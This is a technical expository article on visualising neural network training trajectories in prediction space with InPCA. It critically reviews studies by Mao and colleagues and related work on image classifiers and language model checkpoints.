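A Euclidean distance would avoid negative eigenvalues but bring back the saturation. Quinn and colleagues illustrate this conflict with biased coins. A coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails have no outcome in common, so they are infinitely far apart, yet each is only 0.347 from a fair coin. In a Euclidean space, two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. Quinn and colleagues suggest that InPCA avoids the crowding because its distances break this rule.

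Teoh and colleagues get signed coordinates using a different distance, the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums (p − q) log(p/q) over the outcomes. For two coins with probabilities p and q of heads, it reduces to (p − q)(η_p − η_q), where η is the log odds. Because a product ab equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², a space-like coordinate ½(η + p) and a time-like coordinate ½(η − p) together reproduce every distance exactly. The same construction works for every exponential family, a class of distributions that includes dice, bell curves and the Ising model, with one pair of coordinates for each parameter. InPCA probably needs infinitely many coordinates for a coin, each smaller than the last.

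That reduction in coordinates doesn't help much with image classifiers, where the exact embedding could still need 900,000 coordinates for CIFAR-10. The symmetrised divergence also places the truth infinitely far away, which stretches the last part of every training run. Mao and colleagues note that this stretching could be useful for studying late training.

Teoh and colleagues also contrast these distances with PHATE's potential distance, whose square grows with the square of the number of replicas. The potential distance also departs from the Fisher metric even for small changes, because it gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. Both properties are good reasons not to use it on the predictions of large systems, but they matter less for PHATE itself, whose probabilities describe where a random walk ends up.

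### How much do a few coordinates keep?

A complete InPCA embedding of 151,407 checkpoints has as many coordinates as checkpoints, and a plot shows two or three of them. To measure how much of the centred table W the first d coordinates reproduce, Mao and colleagues use the explained stress:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k}\Lambda_k^2}}.$$

They also use a measure that compares the distances themselves, the "explained pairwise distances":

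$$1-\frac{\sum_{ij}\left|D_{ij}-\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert^2\right|}{\sum_{ij}D_{ij}},$$

where ‖X_i − X_j‖² is the signed sum of squares over the first d coordinates only.

In the three-point example, one coordinate scores 97% on both measures. The two measures differ when there are many small eigenvalues. Suppose one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1 each. The squares of the small ones add up to only 1, compared with 100 for the large one, so the explained stress of the first coordinate is 90%. But the first coordinate explains only 50% of the pairwise distances, because each eigenvalue contributes to the distances in proportion to its size, and the small ones add up to 10, as much as the large one.

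When all the eigenvalues are positive, the explained pairwise distances equal the share of variance explained in ordinary PCA. Explained stress is a different measure, because it sums the squares of the eigenvalues rather than the eigenvalues themselves. Mao and colleagues' description of it as equivalent to explained variance up to the square root is therefore misleading. An explained stress of 90% is easier to reach than 90% of the variance if the remaining variance is spread thinly over many directions.

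In the paper's data for predictions on CIFAR-10's test images, three coordinates have an explained stress of 63%, and fifty reach 95%. Yet ten coordinates explain only 56% of the pairwise distances. A high explained stress is good evidence that a few directions dominate the arrangement, but it doesn't mean that distances in the plot are accurate.

When Mao and colleagues ran ordinary PCA on the probabilities for the training images, three axes captured 91% of the variance, compared with an explained stress of 76% for InPCA. Neither percentage shows whether the distance used was a sensible choice. In the PCA plot, the shortest path from ignorance to truth lies near some of the training trajectories, although by Bhattacharyya distance it is far from all of them.

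### Comparing runs at equal progress

Two networks may follow the same path at different speeds. If one reaches a point in 10 epochs and the other reaches it in 20, comparing them epoch by epoch gives a positive distance even though their paths coincide. Mao and colleagues therefore compare runs by how far each has come from ignorance towards truth.

To measure this, they use the geodesic, the shortest path between the two landmarks. For each input, it is the arc of a great circle on the sphere of square roots. If θ is the angle between distributions u and v on that input, the point a fraction α of the way along the arc is

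$$\sqrt{p^{\alpha}}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_u}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_v}.$$

With ten labels, the angle from ignorance to truth is 71.6 degrees, and halfway along the geodesic the correct label has a probability of 0.66. This probability rises equally for every image, so a network moving along the geodesic would classify every image correctly from its first step. Real networks leave the geodesic because they learn some images long before others.

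The progress of a checkpoint P is the value of α, between 0 and 1, at which the geodesic comes closest to it:

$$s=\underset{\alpha\in[0,1]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\frac1N\sum_{n}\cos^{-1}\sum_c\sqrt{p^n(c)\,p^{n,\alpha}_{0,*}(c)}.$$

Progress is calculated from the average angle instead of the Bhattacharyya distance, which matters for networks that are confidently wrong. An angle can't exceed 90 degrees, however bad the mistake, whereas the Bhattacharyya distance uses a logarithm, which has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives one label a probability of 1 has a progress of 1 as long as its error rate is below 1 − 1/√C, where C is the number of labels. With ten labels, such a classifier could be wrong on 68% of the images, and its loss would be infinite. Networks with high progress and many errors were rare on the training images, where progress and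 error were closely correlated, but some networks had very high progress on test images that they often got wrong.

The progress values turn each run into a continuous curve. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, Mao and colleagues fill in the missing points with the great-circle formula, and they define the distance between runs u and v as

$$d_{\text{traj}}(u,v)=\int_0^1 d_B\left(P_{u(s)},P_{v(s)}\right)ds,$$

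the average Bhattacharyya distance between the two at equal progress. They applied it to networks that reached zero training error. The definition works best when progress rises steadily, since a run that slips back passes the same value of s more than once. It also removes all information about speed, so a claim that one network learns faster than another needs a separate plot of progress against training time.

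### Adding a new network to an old map

Someone who trains another network can place it in an existing embedding without repeating the eigendecomposition. The first step is to measure its Bhattacharyya distance to each of the m networks already there. Centring these distances with the old averages gives a row of numbers W_wu, one for each old network u, and the new coordinates are

$$X_{wk}=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\Lambda_k)}{\sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}}\sum_{u=1}^{m}W_{wu}\,U_{uk}.$$

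This works like triangulation, which finds a position from its distances to known points. Adding the prediction (0.7, 0.3) to the three-point example places it between B and C, at −0.151 on the space-like axis and −0.044 on the time-like axis. Its distances to the three original points are about 0.0002 too small because placing a fourth point exactly would require another axis.

Mao and colleagues print the formula without the sign. The printed version gives mirror-image positions along the time-like axes. In the example, it would put the new point at +0.044, well away from the curve of the other points.

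The same procedure can reduce the computing resources needed for large embeddings. The distance table for 151,407 checkpoints has 22.9 billion entries, or about 183 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Mao and colleagues kept their tables on disk and computed only the leading eigenvectors, but they note that one could decompose the table for a subset of checkpoints and triangulate the rest.

### What is exact and what is lost

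With all m coordinates, InPCA reproduces every Bhattacharyya distance exactly, because W_ii + W_jj − 2W_ij equals D_ij for any symmetric D with zeros on its diagonal. This is true even if the other entries of D are random numbers, so the exact match is not evidence about training. Any evidence for a simple structure has to come from how few coordinates are enough to approximate the distances well.

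InPCA has no settings to tune once the distances are computed, unlike M-PHATE, which has kernel widths and a number of steps. Its axes depend on which checkpoints are included. Repeating some checkpoints moves the centre and changes the view, partly by mixing space-like and time-like directions, although the full set of signed distances stays the same. Mao and colleagues saved checkpoints more often early in training, when networks change quickly, so early training influences their axes more than it would with evenly spaced checkpoints.

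The axes also depend on the embedding method. Quinn and colleagues applied InPCA and diffusion maps to the same intensive distances from a six-parameter cosmological model. The first axis reflected the same parameter in both embeddings, but the second reflected the Hubble constant in InPCA and a different parameter in diffusion maps.

Keeping only three coordinates removes the guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 embedding of training predictions, the second coordinate is time-like. Networks that have nearly finished training appear more than 4 units from the truth if the plot is read as Euclidean, but their actual Bhattacharyya distance from it is below 0.2. Applying the signed formula to the three plotted coordinates gives a negative number, which a Bhattacharyya distance can't be. The coordinates that would correct it are among those left out. Mao and colleagues therefore did their quantitative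 comparisons on the full table of distances and used the plots for display.

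## Do many different networks move along the same manifold?

Mao and colleagues used InPCA to compare the predictions of networks with different designs and training methods as they learned. They reported in *PNAS* in March 2024 that the networks pass through similar predictions and all lie on the same low-dimensional manifold. This means both that a few coordinates can describe all the checkpoints and that different runs take similar paths. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, because a few coordinates could be enough even if the paths were quite different.

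### The experiment

The main experiment trained six architectures on CIFAR-10. Four are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across an image: AllCNN, ConvMixer, and a small and a large residual network (ResNet), which has shortcuts around its layers. The other two are a fully connected network, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and combines information from them.

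Mao and colleagues trained each architecture with three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with Nesterov momentum (which carries part of each weight change over into the next), and Adam. They varied the batch size and learning rate, and used ten random seeds. Some runs used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and some used data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images.

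They started 3,120 runs but excluded 824 that failed, for instance because of numerical errors. The other 2,296 runs produced the 151,407 checkpoints. The results therefore describe networks that train successfully, and large ResNets and ViTs are underrepresented because more of their runs failed. The median training error was at most 1.5% for every architecture. The median test error ranged from 9.6% for the large ResNet to 39.7% for the fully connected network.

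A smaller experiment on ImageNet used five runs each of the residual networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and three runs of a ViT. Each run had about 61 checkpoints, for a total of 792. The table shows the explained stress for both datasets.

| Predictions on | Checkpoints | Dimensions of prediction space | Explained stress, 3 coordinates | Explained stress, 50 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
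| CIFAR-10 test images | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 792 | 49.95 million | 84% | 96% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are more impressive because they cover many configurations. The ImageNet figures come from only 13 runs of three architectures, and those runs stopped at a progress of about 0.9.

The distances between individual networks are harder to preserve. Ten coordinates fitted to the CIFAR-10 test predictions keep only 56% of them, so much of the difference between two networks on new images lies outside these coordinates. Coordinates built from the training predictions do almost as well on the test predictions, at 52%, so networks that differ on the training images tend to differ in a similar way on new ones.

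The embedding of training predictions depends little on which images go into it. When Mao and colleagues rebuilt it from only 50 of the 50,000 training images, its leading coordinates preserved the full set of distances almost as well as before. Small samples of test images gave more diffuse embeddings. The paper's main text calls the share of the distances that these embeddings preserved "quite high", but a figure caption calls it "low".

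### Which choices change the path?

Evidence that runs share a path has to come from the distances between whole runs. Explained stress can't provide it, because three straight lines pointing in different directions fit perfectly into three dimensions. Networks that start near ignorance and finish near the truth also have both ends in common, even if they take different paths in between.

For this comparison, Mao and colleagues took the networks that reached zero training error and measured the average Bhattacharyya distance between them at equal progress. They averaged over random seeds, then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each configuration in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The resulting tree shows each merger at a height equal to the distance between the two clusters, so similar configurations join near the bottom.

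The tree divides mainly by architecture, with convolutional networks in one large group and fully connected networks and ViTs in another. Within the convolutional group, runs with Adam resemble one another more than they resemble runs with either kind of SGD. For fully connected networks and ViTs, the optimiser matters little and augmentation matters more. Weight decay hardly changes the path for any architecture.

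In a second test, Mao and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the distance between two runs from their configurations and their distances to the geodesic between ignorance and truth. They then ran a permutation test, shuffling the values of one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Architecture was the most important input, followed by batch size and optimiser.

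This ranking depends on which settings the experiment compared. The architectures were very different, but the largest batch was only five times the size of the smallest. The team also raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which is meant to keep large batches from increasing test error. Batch size might have mattered more over a wider range or without this adjustment.

Architectures differ more on test images. Fully connected networks and ViTs each follow two separate paths, one for runs with augmentation and one for runs without, while augmentation makes only a minor difference to convolutional networks. Runs of the same architecture still tend to make the same mistakes, which is more surprising than their agreement on training images, because almost all runs end up with the correct answers there.

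### What does "the same manifold" mean?

At equal progress, two runs with different configurations are typically separated by a Bhattacharyya distance of about 0.15, while ignorance and truth are 1.15 apart. InPCA treats these distances as squared lengths, so the lengths to compare are their square roots, 0.39 and 1.07. The gap between two runs is therefore 36% of the length from ignorance to truth. The ratio of the Bhattacharyya distances themselves is only 13%, which makes the runs look closer than they are in the embedding.

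The random seed alone also produces sizeable differences. Runs that differ only in seed have a median distance of about 0.05 from their average. If they deviate from that average independently, two such runs are about 0.1 apart, roughly the average distance between runs in the convolutional group. The clusters still appear when every seed is plotted separately, probably because a change of architecture, unlike a change of seed, shifts the predictions in a consistent direction.

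"The same manifold" therefore means a narrow region of prediction space that contains a bundle of paths, rather than a single curve. Different architectures occupy different parts of this region. On ImageNet, Mao and colleagues describe the parts covered by ViTs and ResNets as different. The region also appears to be curved, since when they averaged the probabilities from 30 AllCNN runs, the averages lay visibly outside it.

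The claim applies only to predictions. Mao and colleagues also examined the weights of networks with the same configuration but different seeds, and found that a few principal components could not describe them. The share of variance in the top components fell in proportion to the number of seeds, as expected if each run moved through weight space in its own direction.

All the paths are close to the geodesic near the beginning and end of training but far from it in between, with AllCNNs the closest and large ResNets the farthest. Every architecture is farther from the geodesic on test images than on training images. On test images, the differences between architectures are small except late in training, when fully connected networks and ViTs are especially far from the geodesic.

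### Do larger networks follow the path faster?

The small and large ResNets follow similar paths, but the large one makes more progress for the same number of weight updates. ResNet-50 likewise makes more progress than ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues infer that larger and smaller networks make the same kind of predictions but larger ones learn faster. They suggest that better training methods might let small networks match the test error of large ones.

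Late in training, the large ResNet may be ahead of the small one partly because it is more confident in answers that both get right, since progress depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Among networks with low error, large ResNets have unusually high progress for their error rate, and AllCNNs have unusually low progress.

It is also unclear whether more training would help the small network on new images. Both networks come close to the truth on the training images, with median errors of 0.6% for the small network and zero for the larger one, but their median test errors are 17.6% and 9.6%. The small network has few training errors left to correct, yet it makes nearly twice as many errors on new images as the larger one.

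### Starting from random labels

Networks normally start near ignorance, so their early paths might be similar only because they begin in the same place. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained AllCNNs on three versions of CIFAR-10 with random labels, then continued training with the correct labels. The networks did not fit the random labels perfectly, but they began the second stage far from ignorance.

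A set of random labels agrees with the truth on about one image in ten. The geodesic from such labels to the truth stays at least about 0.83 from ignorance, but the networks' smallest distance from ignorance was between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the seed. They joined the usual paths at various points beyond ignorance, so they didn't first unlearn all the wrong labels and then start again.

Most of the networks were less than 0.15 from networks that had started normally by a progress of about 0.27, which they typically reached within three epochs. A distance of 0.15 is also typical between networks with different configurations. Three coordinates gave an explained stress of more than 87% for the combined set of runs.

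This is good evidence that the shared path doesn't depend entirely on a shared starting point. However, the second stage used only one architecture, with plain SGD and no augmentation or weight decay. The result also holds only in part for test images. On these, the networks came close to the normal paths in the middle of training but then left them and ended with higher test errors, so fitting random labels first had a lasting effect that was not visible on the training images.

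### Networks that leave the manifold

In the CIFAR-10 embedding, about 1,500 checkpoints lie far from the main group, in a scattered cloud near ignorance. They come from 370 runs, but 145 of those runs produced more than 85% of them. All of these checkpoints have an error rate of 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, but they are not at ignorance because their probabilities are not uniform.

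To find out which runs stray from the manifold, Mao and colleagues looked at checkpoints with a Bhattacharyya distance of more than 2 from the truth, which corresponds to a cross-entropy loss above 4. These networks have a higher loss than the 2.30 at ignorance because they are confident in wrong answers.

About 35% of these checkpoints come from the early training of networks that used SGD, with or without momentum, and batches of more than 500 images. About 55% come from later in training, mostly from networks trained with Adam. None comes from an AllCNN. Mao and colleagues speculate that Adam's excursions are related to its tendency to give higher test errors than SGD on image classification, but they did not test this.

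More than half of the networks in the cloud near ignorance eventually reached zero training error, and further training brought them back to the main group. A network can evidently leave the shared path and still learn the task. Given these cases and the 824 excluded runs, the results show only that successful training usually follows the path.

### Networks trained for different tasks

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments each compared networks learning the same classes. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, compared networks learning different classes. The six tasks in their main experiment included recognising 118 kinds of dog, recognising a random 333 of ImageNet's classes, and recognising all 1,000.

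A network trained only on dogs has no outputs for trucks, so it isn't a point in the prediction space for all of ImageNet. Ramesh and colleagues solved this with a procedure called imprinting. They keep the trained network up to its last hidden layer and average that layer's activations over labelled images of each class. They then scale each average to unit length and use it as the weights of a new output for that class. This lets the network give probabilities for all 1,000 classes without further training.

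Three coordinates had an explained stress of 80% for 2,430 points, made up of 1,830 checkpoints and 600 averages over seeds. The averages may have raised the figure slightly because they add no independent variation. The 80% is an explained stress, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of pairwise distances preserved.

The dog networks made 63% as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as networks trained on all of it, and the networks trained on a random third of the classes made 92% as much. The new outputs contribute to this progress, since imprinting uses labelled examples of every class. But they can't explain all of it, because progress on ImageNet kept rising as the networks trained longer on their own tasks.

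The distances between paths also partly match WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. Networks trained on instruments and on vehicles follow paths closer to each other than to those of networks trained on animals. The distances are calculated without using WordNet, so this agreement suggests that they reflect real similarities between tasks.

#### A training method with a different path

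Episodic meta-learning trains a network on a long series of small classification problems, each with only a few of the classes. With two CIFAR-10 classes at a time, the path through prediction space was about 40 times as long as in ordinary training, and three coordinates had an explained stress of only 41%. With five classes at a time, the path was very similar to the ordinary one. So not every way of training an image classifier gives a high explained stress.

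Ramesh and colleagues conclude that episodic and ordinary training follow different paths but eventually fit similar models. This conclusion holds better for the five-class version than for the two-class version, which did not reach good test accuracy on all ten classes.

They also use "similar" loosely in other comparisons. SimCLR learns without labels by giving two altered copies of the same image similar internal representations. They describe its path on CIFAR-10 as quite close to that of ordinary training with labels. Yet the distance between the two paths is about 20 times the "tube radius", the largest distance of any seed's run from the average path, so the two methods are still easy to tell apart.

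### Paths through a prompt

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) applied InPCA to language models in *Density Estimation with LLMs*. Each path shows how a model's predictions change as its prompt gets longer. The weights stay fixed, so these are not training trajectories.

They drew up to 200 two-digit numbers at random from a hidden distribution, such as a bell curve, and gave them to LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral as a list. After each number, they recorded the probability the model assigned to every possible next number from 0 to 99. As the list grows, the predictions move from nearly uniform, which corresponds to ignorance, toward the hidden distribution, which corresponds to truth.

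Two coordinates captured about 90% of the variance in the distances, and the three models followed similar paths. This percentage isn't comparable with explained stress. Liu and colleagues also used the Hellinger distance, which causes no problem here because each point is a single distribution over 100 outcomes rather than a product of thousands of distributions.

The same picture includes two standard statistical methods for comparison. A histogram that begins with one imaginary observation in every bin moves along the geodesic. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed number and adds the bumps up, stays close to the curve of all centred bell-shaped distributions. The language models' paths lie between the two but closer to that of kernel density estimation.

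This led Liu and colleagues to model LLaMA-2's predictions as kernel density estimation with a kernel whose width and shape change with the length of the prompt. With these two adjustable parameters, their model reproduced much of LLaMA-2's behaviour. They used the embedding well, drawing a specific hypothesis from it and then testing that hypothesis against the predictions themselves. But their result is not evidence that language models share a path during training.

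### Checkpoints of language models

Prediction space is much larger for language models than for image classifiers, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text. To keep the comparison manageable, work from 2025 uses only the probability each model assigns to the actual text.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector (2025)* describes each model by the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 fixed texts. It then centres the resulting table twice, first subtracting each model's average over the texts and then each text's average over the models. If **q**ᵢ is the centred row for model i and N is the number of texts, then

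$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\frac{\lVert \mathbf q_i-\mathbf q_j\rVert^2}{N}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the left is the extra code length needed to store text from one model with a code designed for the other. The approximation works because, for two similar distributions, twice the KL divergence is close to the variance of the difference between their log probabilities.

A map of centred log probabilities shows how models differ from text to text, but leaves out improvement that is equal on all texts. Suppose one model gives three texts log probabilities of −100, −200 and −300, and another gives them −90, −190 and −290. The second model is better by 10 on every text, but subtracting each model's average turns both rows into (100, 0, −100), so the two models are at the same point. Centring removes a model's average loss, whereas the first coordinate in Mao and colleagues'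 CIFAR-10 embedding mainly reflects the loss.

Capturing 90% of the variance among 1,018 finished models took 42 dimensions, and capturing 95% took 82. Both numbers are small compared with the maximum of 1,017, but much larger than the three coordinates in most pictures of image classifiers. This result is hard to compare directly with the image-classifier results because these models differ in their training data and the percentages measure variance instead of explained stress.

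*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models released with copies saved throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, and seven seeds of the smallest. It excluded two other seeds because their loss spiked suddenly, so it too describes runs that went smoothly. The table gives the median divergence for several comparisons.

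| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Different seeds, end of training | 0.12 |
| Different sizes, end of training | 0.48 |
| A model before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of finished models of any type | 2.2 |

Models that differ only in their seed end up closer to each other than a typical model is to its own compressed version, although the compression figures come from a different set of models. The divergence between models of different sizes grows with the size gap, from 0.28 between the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models to 1.7 between the 410-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

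Mao and colleagues found that larger ResNets follow the same path faster, but these numbers don't show whether larger language models do too. Kishino and colleagues compared the sizes only at the end of training, when a faster model would be further along even on a shared path. A better test would be to find the checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model closest to the finished 410-million-parameter model. If the two were about as far apart as two runs with different seeds, a shared path would be plausible. The published map can't replace this test because t-SNE does not preserve large distances. The divergences are also least reliable for the earliest checkpoints, since the approximation assumes that both models already predict the texts well.

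The study does support the contrast between weights and predictions: the weights continue to drift while the predictions stay in a small region. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance from the starting checkpoint grows roughly in proportion to time in weight space, but only as about the 0.2 power of time in the space of log probabilities, where a tenfold increase in time raises it by about 60%.

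*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the per-token KL divergence between language models trained with different seeds over the course of training. After an initial uniform phase, the models quickly become more alike, then quickly become less alike, and finally converge again slowly. This last phase is faster in larger models and does not occur in the smaller ones.

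This may not conflict with the results for image classifiers, where the spread between seeds is about the same at every stage, because Mao and colleagues compared networks at equal progress, while Fehlauer and colleagues compared them at the same point in training. Two models that learn the same things in the same order but at different speeds would differ at the same point in training but not at equal progress. Speed alone is less likely to explain the differences between the small models, which remain apart late in training, when predictions change slowly.

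Agreement between seeds also depends on the kind of word. Fehlauer and colleagues found that it comes sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words. The choice of tokens may therefore affect whether two language models appear to share a path.

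## Why would the manifold have so few dimensions?

Three coordinates gave an explained stress of 76% for all the CIFAR-10 runs together, even though a large enough network can fit any set of labels and its predictions could in principle reach almost any point of prediction space. One possible reason is that the runs start and finish in the same places. Another is that they learn the same images first, possibly because of the statistics of natural data and the way gradient descent responds to them.

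### A start, a finish and two averages

Runs that begin near ignorance and end near truth have to cover the distance between the two, so the line joining them accounts for one dimension. Mao and colleagues propose that two more directions are nearly enough: the one in which networks set out and the one in which they arrive. To test this, they built an InPCA embedding from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of early checkpoints and an average of late ones. The average at progress s is

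$$P_s=\frac1Z\sum_{P'}\exp\left(-\frac{(s_{P'}-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)P',$$

where s_P′ is the progress of checkpoint P′, Z makes the weights add up to 1, and σ is 0.05. A checkpoint whose progress differs from s by 0.1 gets 14% of the weight of one exactly at s.

Four points span at most three dimensions. Mao and colleagues placed the other checkpoints in this space by triangulation, with the averages taken at a progress of 0.2 and 0.8. They report that the three coordinates preserved a very high share of the pairwise distances, about as much as the first eight coordinates of the original embedding. When they rotated one embedding to match the other, the root-mean-square difference between corresponding points was 0.06, compared with a distance of about 1.07 between ignorance and truth. The comparison left out the checkpoints that stray from the manifold. This may be why three coordinates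 could match eight, since the original axes also had to represent those checkpoints.

A simplified case shows how much of the low dimensionality shared endpoints alone can explain. Suppose 100 networks each learn 50,000 images one at a time, at an even pace, and each checkpoint is a row with a 1 for every image learned so far and a 0 for the rest. Every run then starts at all zeros and ends at all ones. PCA on these rows gives very different results depending on whether the networks learn the images in the same order.

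| Order of learning | Variance captured by three axes | Explained stress of three axes |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every run | 83% | 92% |
| Random and different in every run | 34% | 88% |

If each network learns the images in a random order, one axis (how many images it has learned) holds a third of the variance. The rest is spread thinly over hundreds of directions, which have little effect on explained stress. A high explained stress could therefore come almost entirely from shared endpoints.

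The four-point reconstruction is better evidence. If the orders were random, the early and late averages would fall almost exactly on the straight line between the endpoints, and the reconstruction would recover only about a third of the distances. The real networks evidently leave that line in a common direction. But the two averages come from the trained networks themselves, so the reconstruction describes this shared deviation without explaining it.

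Mao and colleagues also point out that the leading coordinates capture most of the geodesic. They infer that the low dimension isn't a direct consequence of gradient-based training, since natural gradient descent would follow the geodesic but ordinary gradient methods do not. This is weak evidence, because the geodesic has the same endpoints as the runs, so the coordinates would capture much of it anyway.

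### Easy images first

Mao and colleagues suggest that networks share a detour because they fit the same easy images early and the same difficult ones late. They cite earlier work that measured this order, but did not measure it themselves.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, recorded each network as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each example it classified correctly. They then calculated the share of networks that classified each example correctly at each epoch. In their largest test, they trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starts. If these networks learned independently and each had reached 60% accuracy, about 16 of them would classify a typical image correctly, and the chance that all 27 would do so is one in a million.

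After a few epochs, most images were classified correctly by either nearly all the networks or almost none. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first, and networks rarely misclassified an image once they had learned it. The same happened on validation images and with 100 text classifiers that sorted programming questions by language. When Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on separate parts of a training set, the networks still came to classify the shared test images correctly in almost the same order.

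The order also carried over between architectures. Stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker ones learned, then learned others. This fits the finding that small and large ResNets follow similar paths at different speeds.

Hacohen and colleagues also found cases without a shared order. Networks learned some artificial image datasets successfully, and memorised shuffled labels, but in a different order each time. AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, learned a standard dataset in an order that correlated little with that of neural networks. The order therefore depends on both the data and the kind of learner.

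Shuffled labels are a useful test of the argument from endpoints. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the paths were still effectively low-dimensional, so they concluded that the labels needn't contain learnable patterns for this to happen. Hacohen and colleagues found no shared order with shuffled labels. Together, these results suggest that a high explained stress doesn't require a shared order, just as it doesn't in the simplified case.

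More recent evidence for a shared order comes from language models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token usually stays level, drops over a short interval and levels off again. Many of these drops happen early, and progressively fewer happen later. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at similar times, although the paper shows this with representative tokens rather than a count over the whole validation set.

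So the smooth overall loss curve is the sum of a very large number of separate drops. The manifold can still have few dimensions as long as the networks go through these drops in the same order. In the simplified case, each network goes through 50,000 learning events, yet three axes capture 83% of the variance.

Some of what makes an image easy may be measurable before any classifier trains on it. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that generative models with quite different designs rank CIFAR-10 images similarly from simple to complex. The rank correlation between a diffusion model and PixelCNN++, for example, is 0.89. The rankings also agree with the images' complexity as measured by JPEG compression, but they don't show whether classifiers learn the images in that order.

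### Data with a few dominant directions

The other possible cause is the data. In many datasets, the variance falls by a roughly constant factor from each principal direction to the next. Physicists call such a spectrum of variances "sloppy". *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) shows steep spectra of this kind for the pixels of CIFAR-10, numerical representations of Wikipedia text and recordings of birds.

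In the *PNAS* study, Mao and colleagues had already tested the effect of such a spectrum on artificial data. They drew 5,000 training inputs with 200 coordinates each and used a "teacher", a small network with random weights, to sort them into five classes. They trained "student" networks with one or two hidden layers to reproduce these labels. In the sloppy version of the data, each direction had 39% less variance than the one before, so the first ten directions accounted for more than 99% of the total. In the isotropic version, all directions had the same or nearly the same variance.

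The paper's main text reports that ten coordinates had an explained stress of 87% for both kinds of data when the students started near ignorance. The appendix reports 99% for what appears to be the same experiment, with a slightly lower figure for sloppy data. Either way, a sloppy spectrum was not necessary for a high explained stress.

Mao and colleagues then started the students from ten distant points by drawing the initial weights from a much wider distribution, so that each untrained network already made predictions with near-total confidence. Ten coordinates still had an explained stress of 85%. The training paths as a whole were low-dimensional, even though the predictions at the start and after 0.5% of training did not lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

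With sloppy data, runs from distant starts quickly merged and approached the truth together, although they spread out more near the end. With isotropic data, runs remained more clearly separated by both starting point and training settings, and three coordinates explained less of the stress.

Mao and colleagues attribute the low dimension to the structure of typical data and to training that starts near ignorance. But their numbers hardly change when either is removed (87% with isotropic data, 85% with ten starts). Every run still ends near the truth, though, and ten coordinates can accommodate several starting points. The data's spectrum appears to matter more for whether paths merge than for how many coordinates they need.

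### What a linear model predicts

The 2025 paper replaces the network with linear regression, where the geometry can be worked out exactly. The model has n training examples and more than n weights. It minimises squared error by gradient descent on the full dataset, with a step size α small enough for the error to shrink steadily. The true weights and the initial weights are random, with variances σ\*² and σ_w².

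Let r_t be the list of errors on the n examples after t steps, and let K be the n × n matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by n. Then

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\alpha K)\,r_t.$$

Along the eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ_i, the error is multiplied by 1 − αλ_i at each step. The analysis assumes a sloppy spectrum, λ_i = e^(−(i−1)c), where a larger c means a steeper decline. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the error halves in one step along the first direction, in about 10 steps along the fifth and in about 124 along the tenth. Gradient descent therefore fits the dominant directions first, whatever the random start.

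To find the number of dimensions, Mao and colleagues apply PCA to the errors from infinitely many random starts over T steps. Writing K_d for I − αK and K_T for the average of its powers from 0 to T − 1, they get a covariance matrix with three parts:

$$P(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}K_d^t\,yy^\top K_d^t+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}K_d^{2t}K-K_T\,yy^\top K_T.$$

The term with the sum over yy^⊤ comes from the targets y and describes the path all runs share. The σ_w² term describes how far the runs spread around that path because of their initial weights. The last term subtracts the average position and has only one dimension.

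**The shared path.** The eigenvalues of the target part fall at least geometrically, at a rate that doesn't depend on how long training lasts. For 50 examples and c = 0.2, Mao and colleagues' bound implies that the 11th eigenvalue is at most about 6% of the first and the 21st at most about 0.1%. They find that the eigenvalues actually fall about twice as fast, typically.

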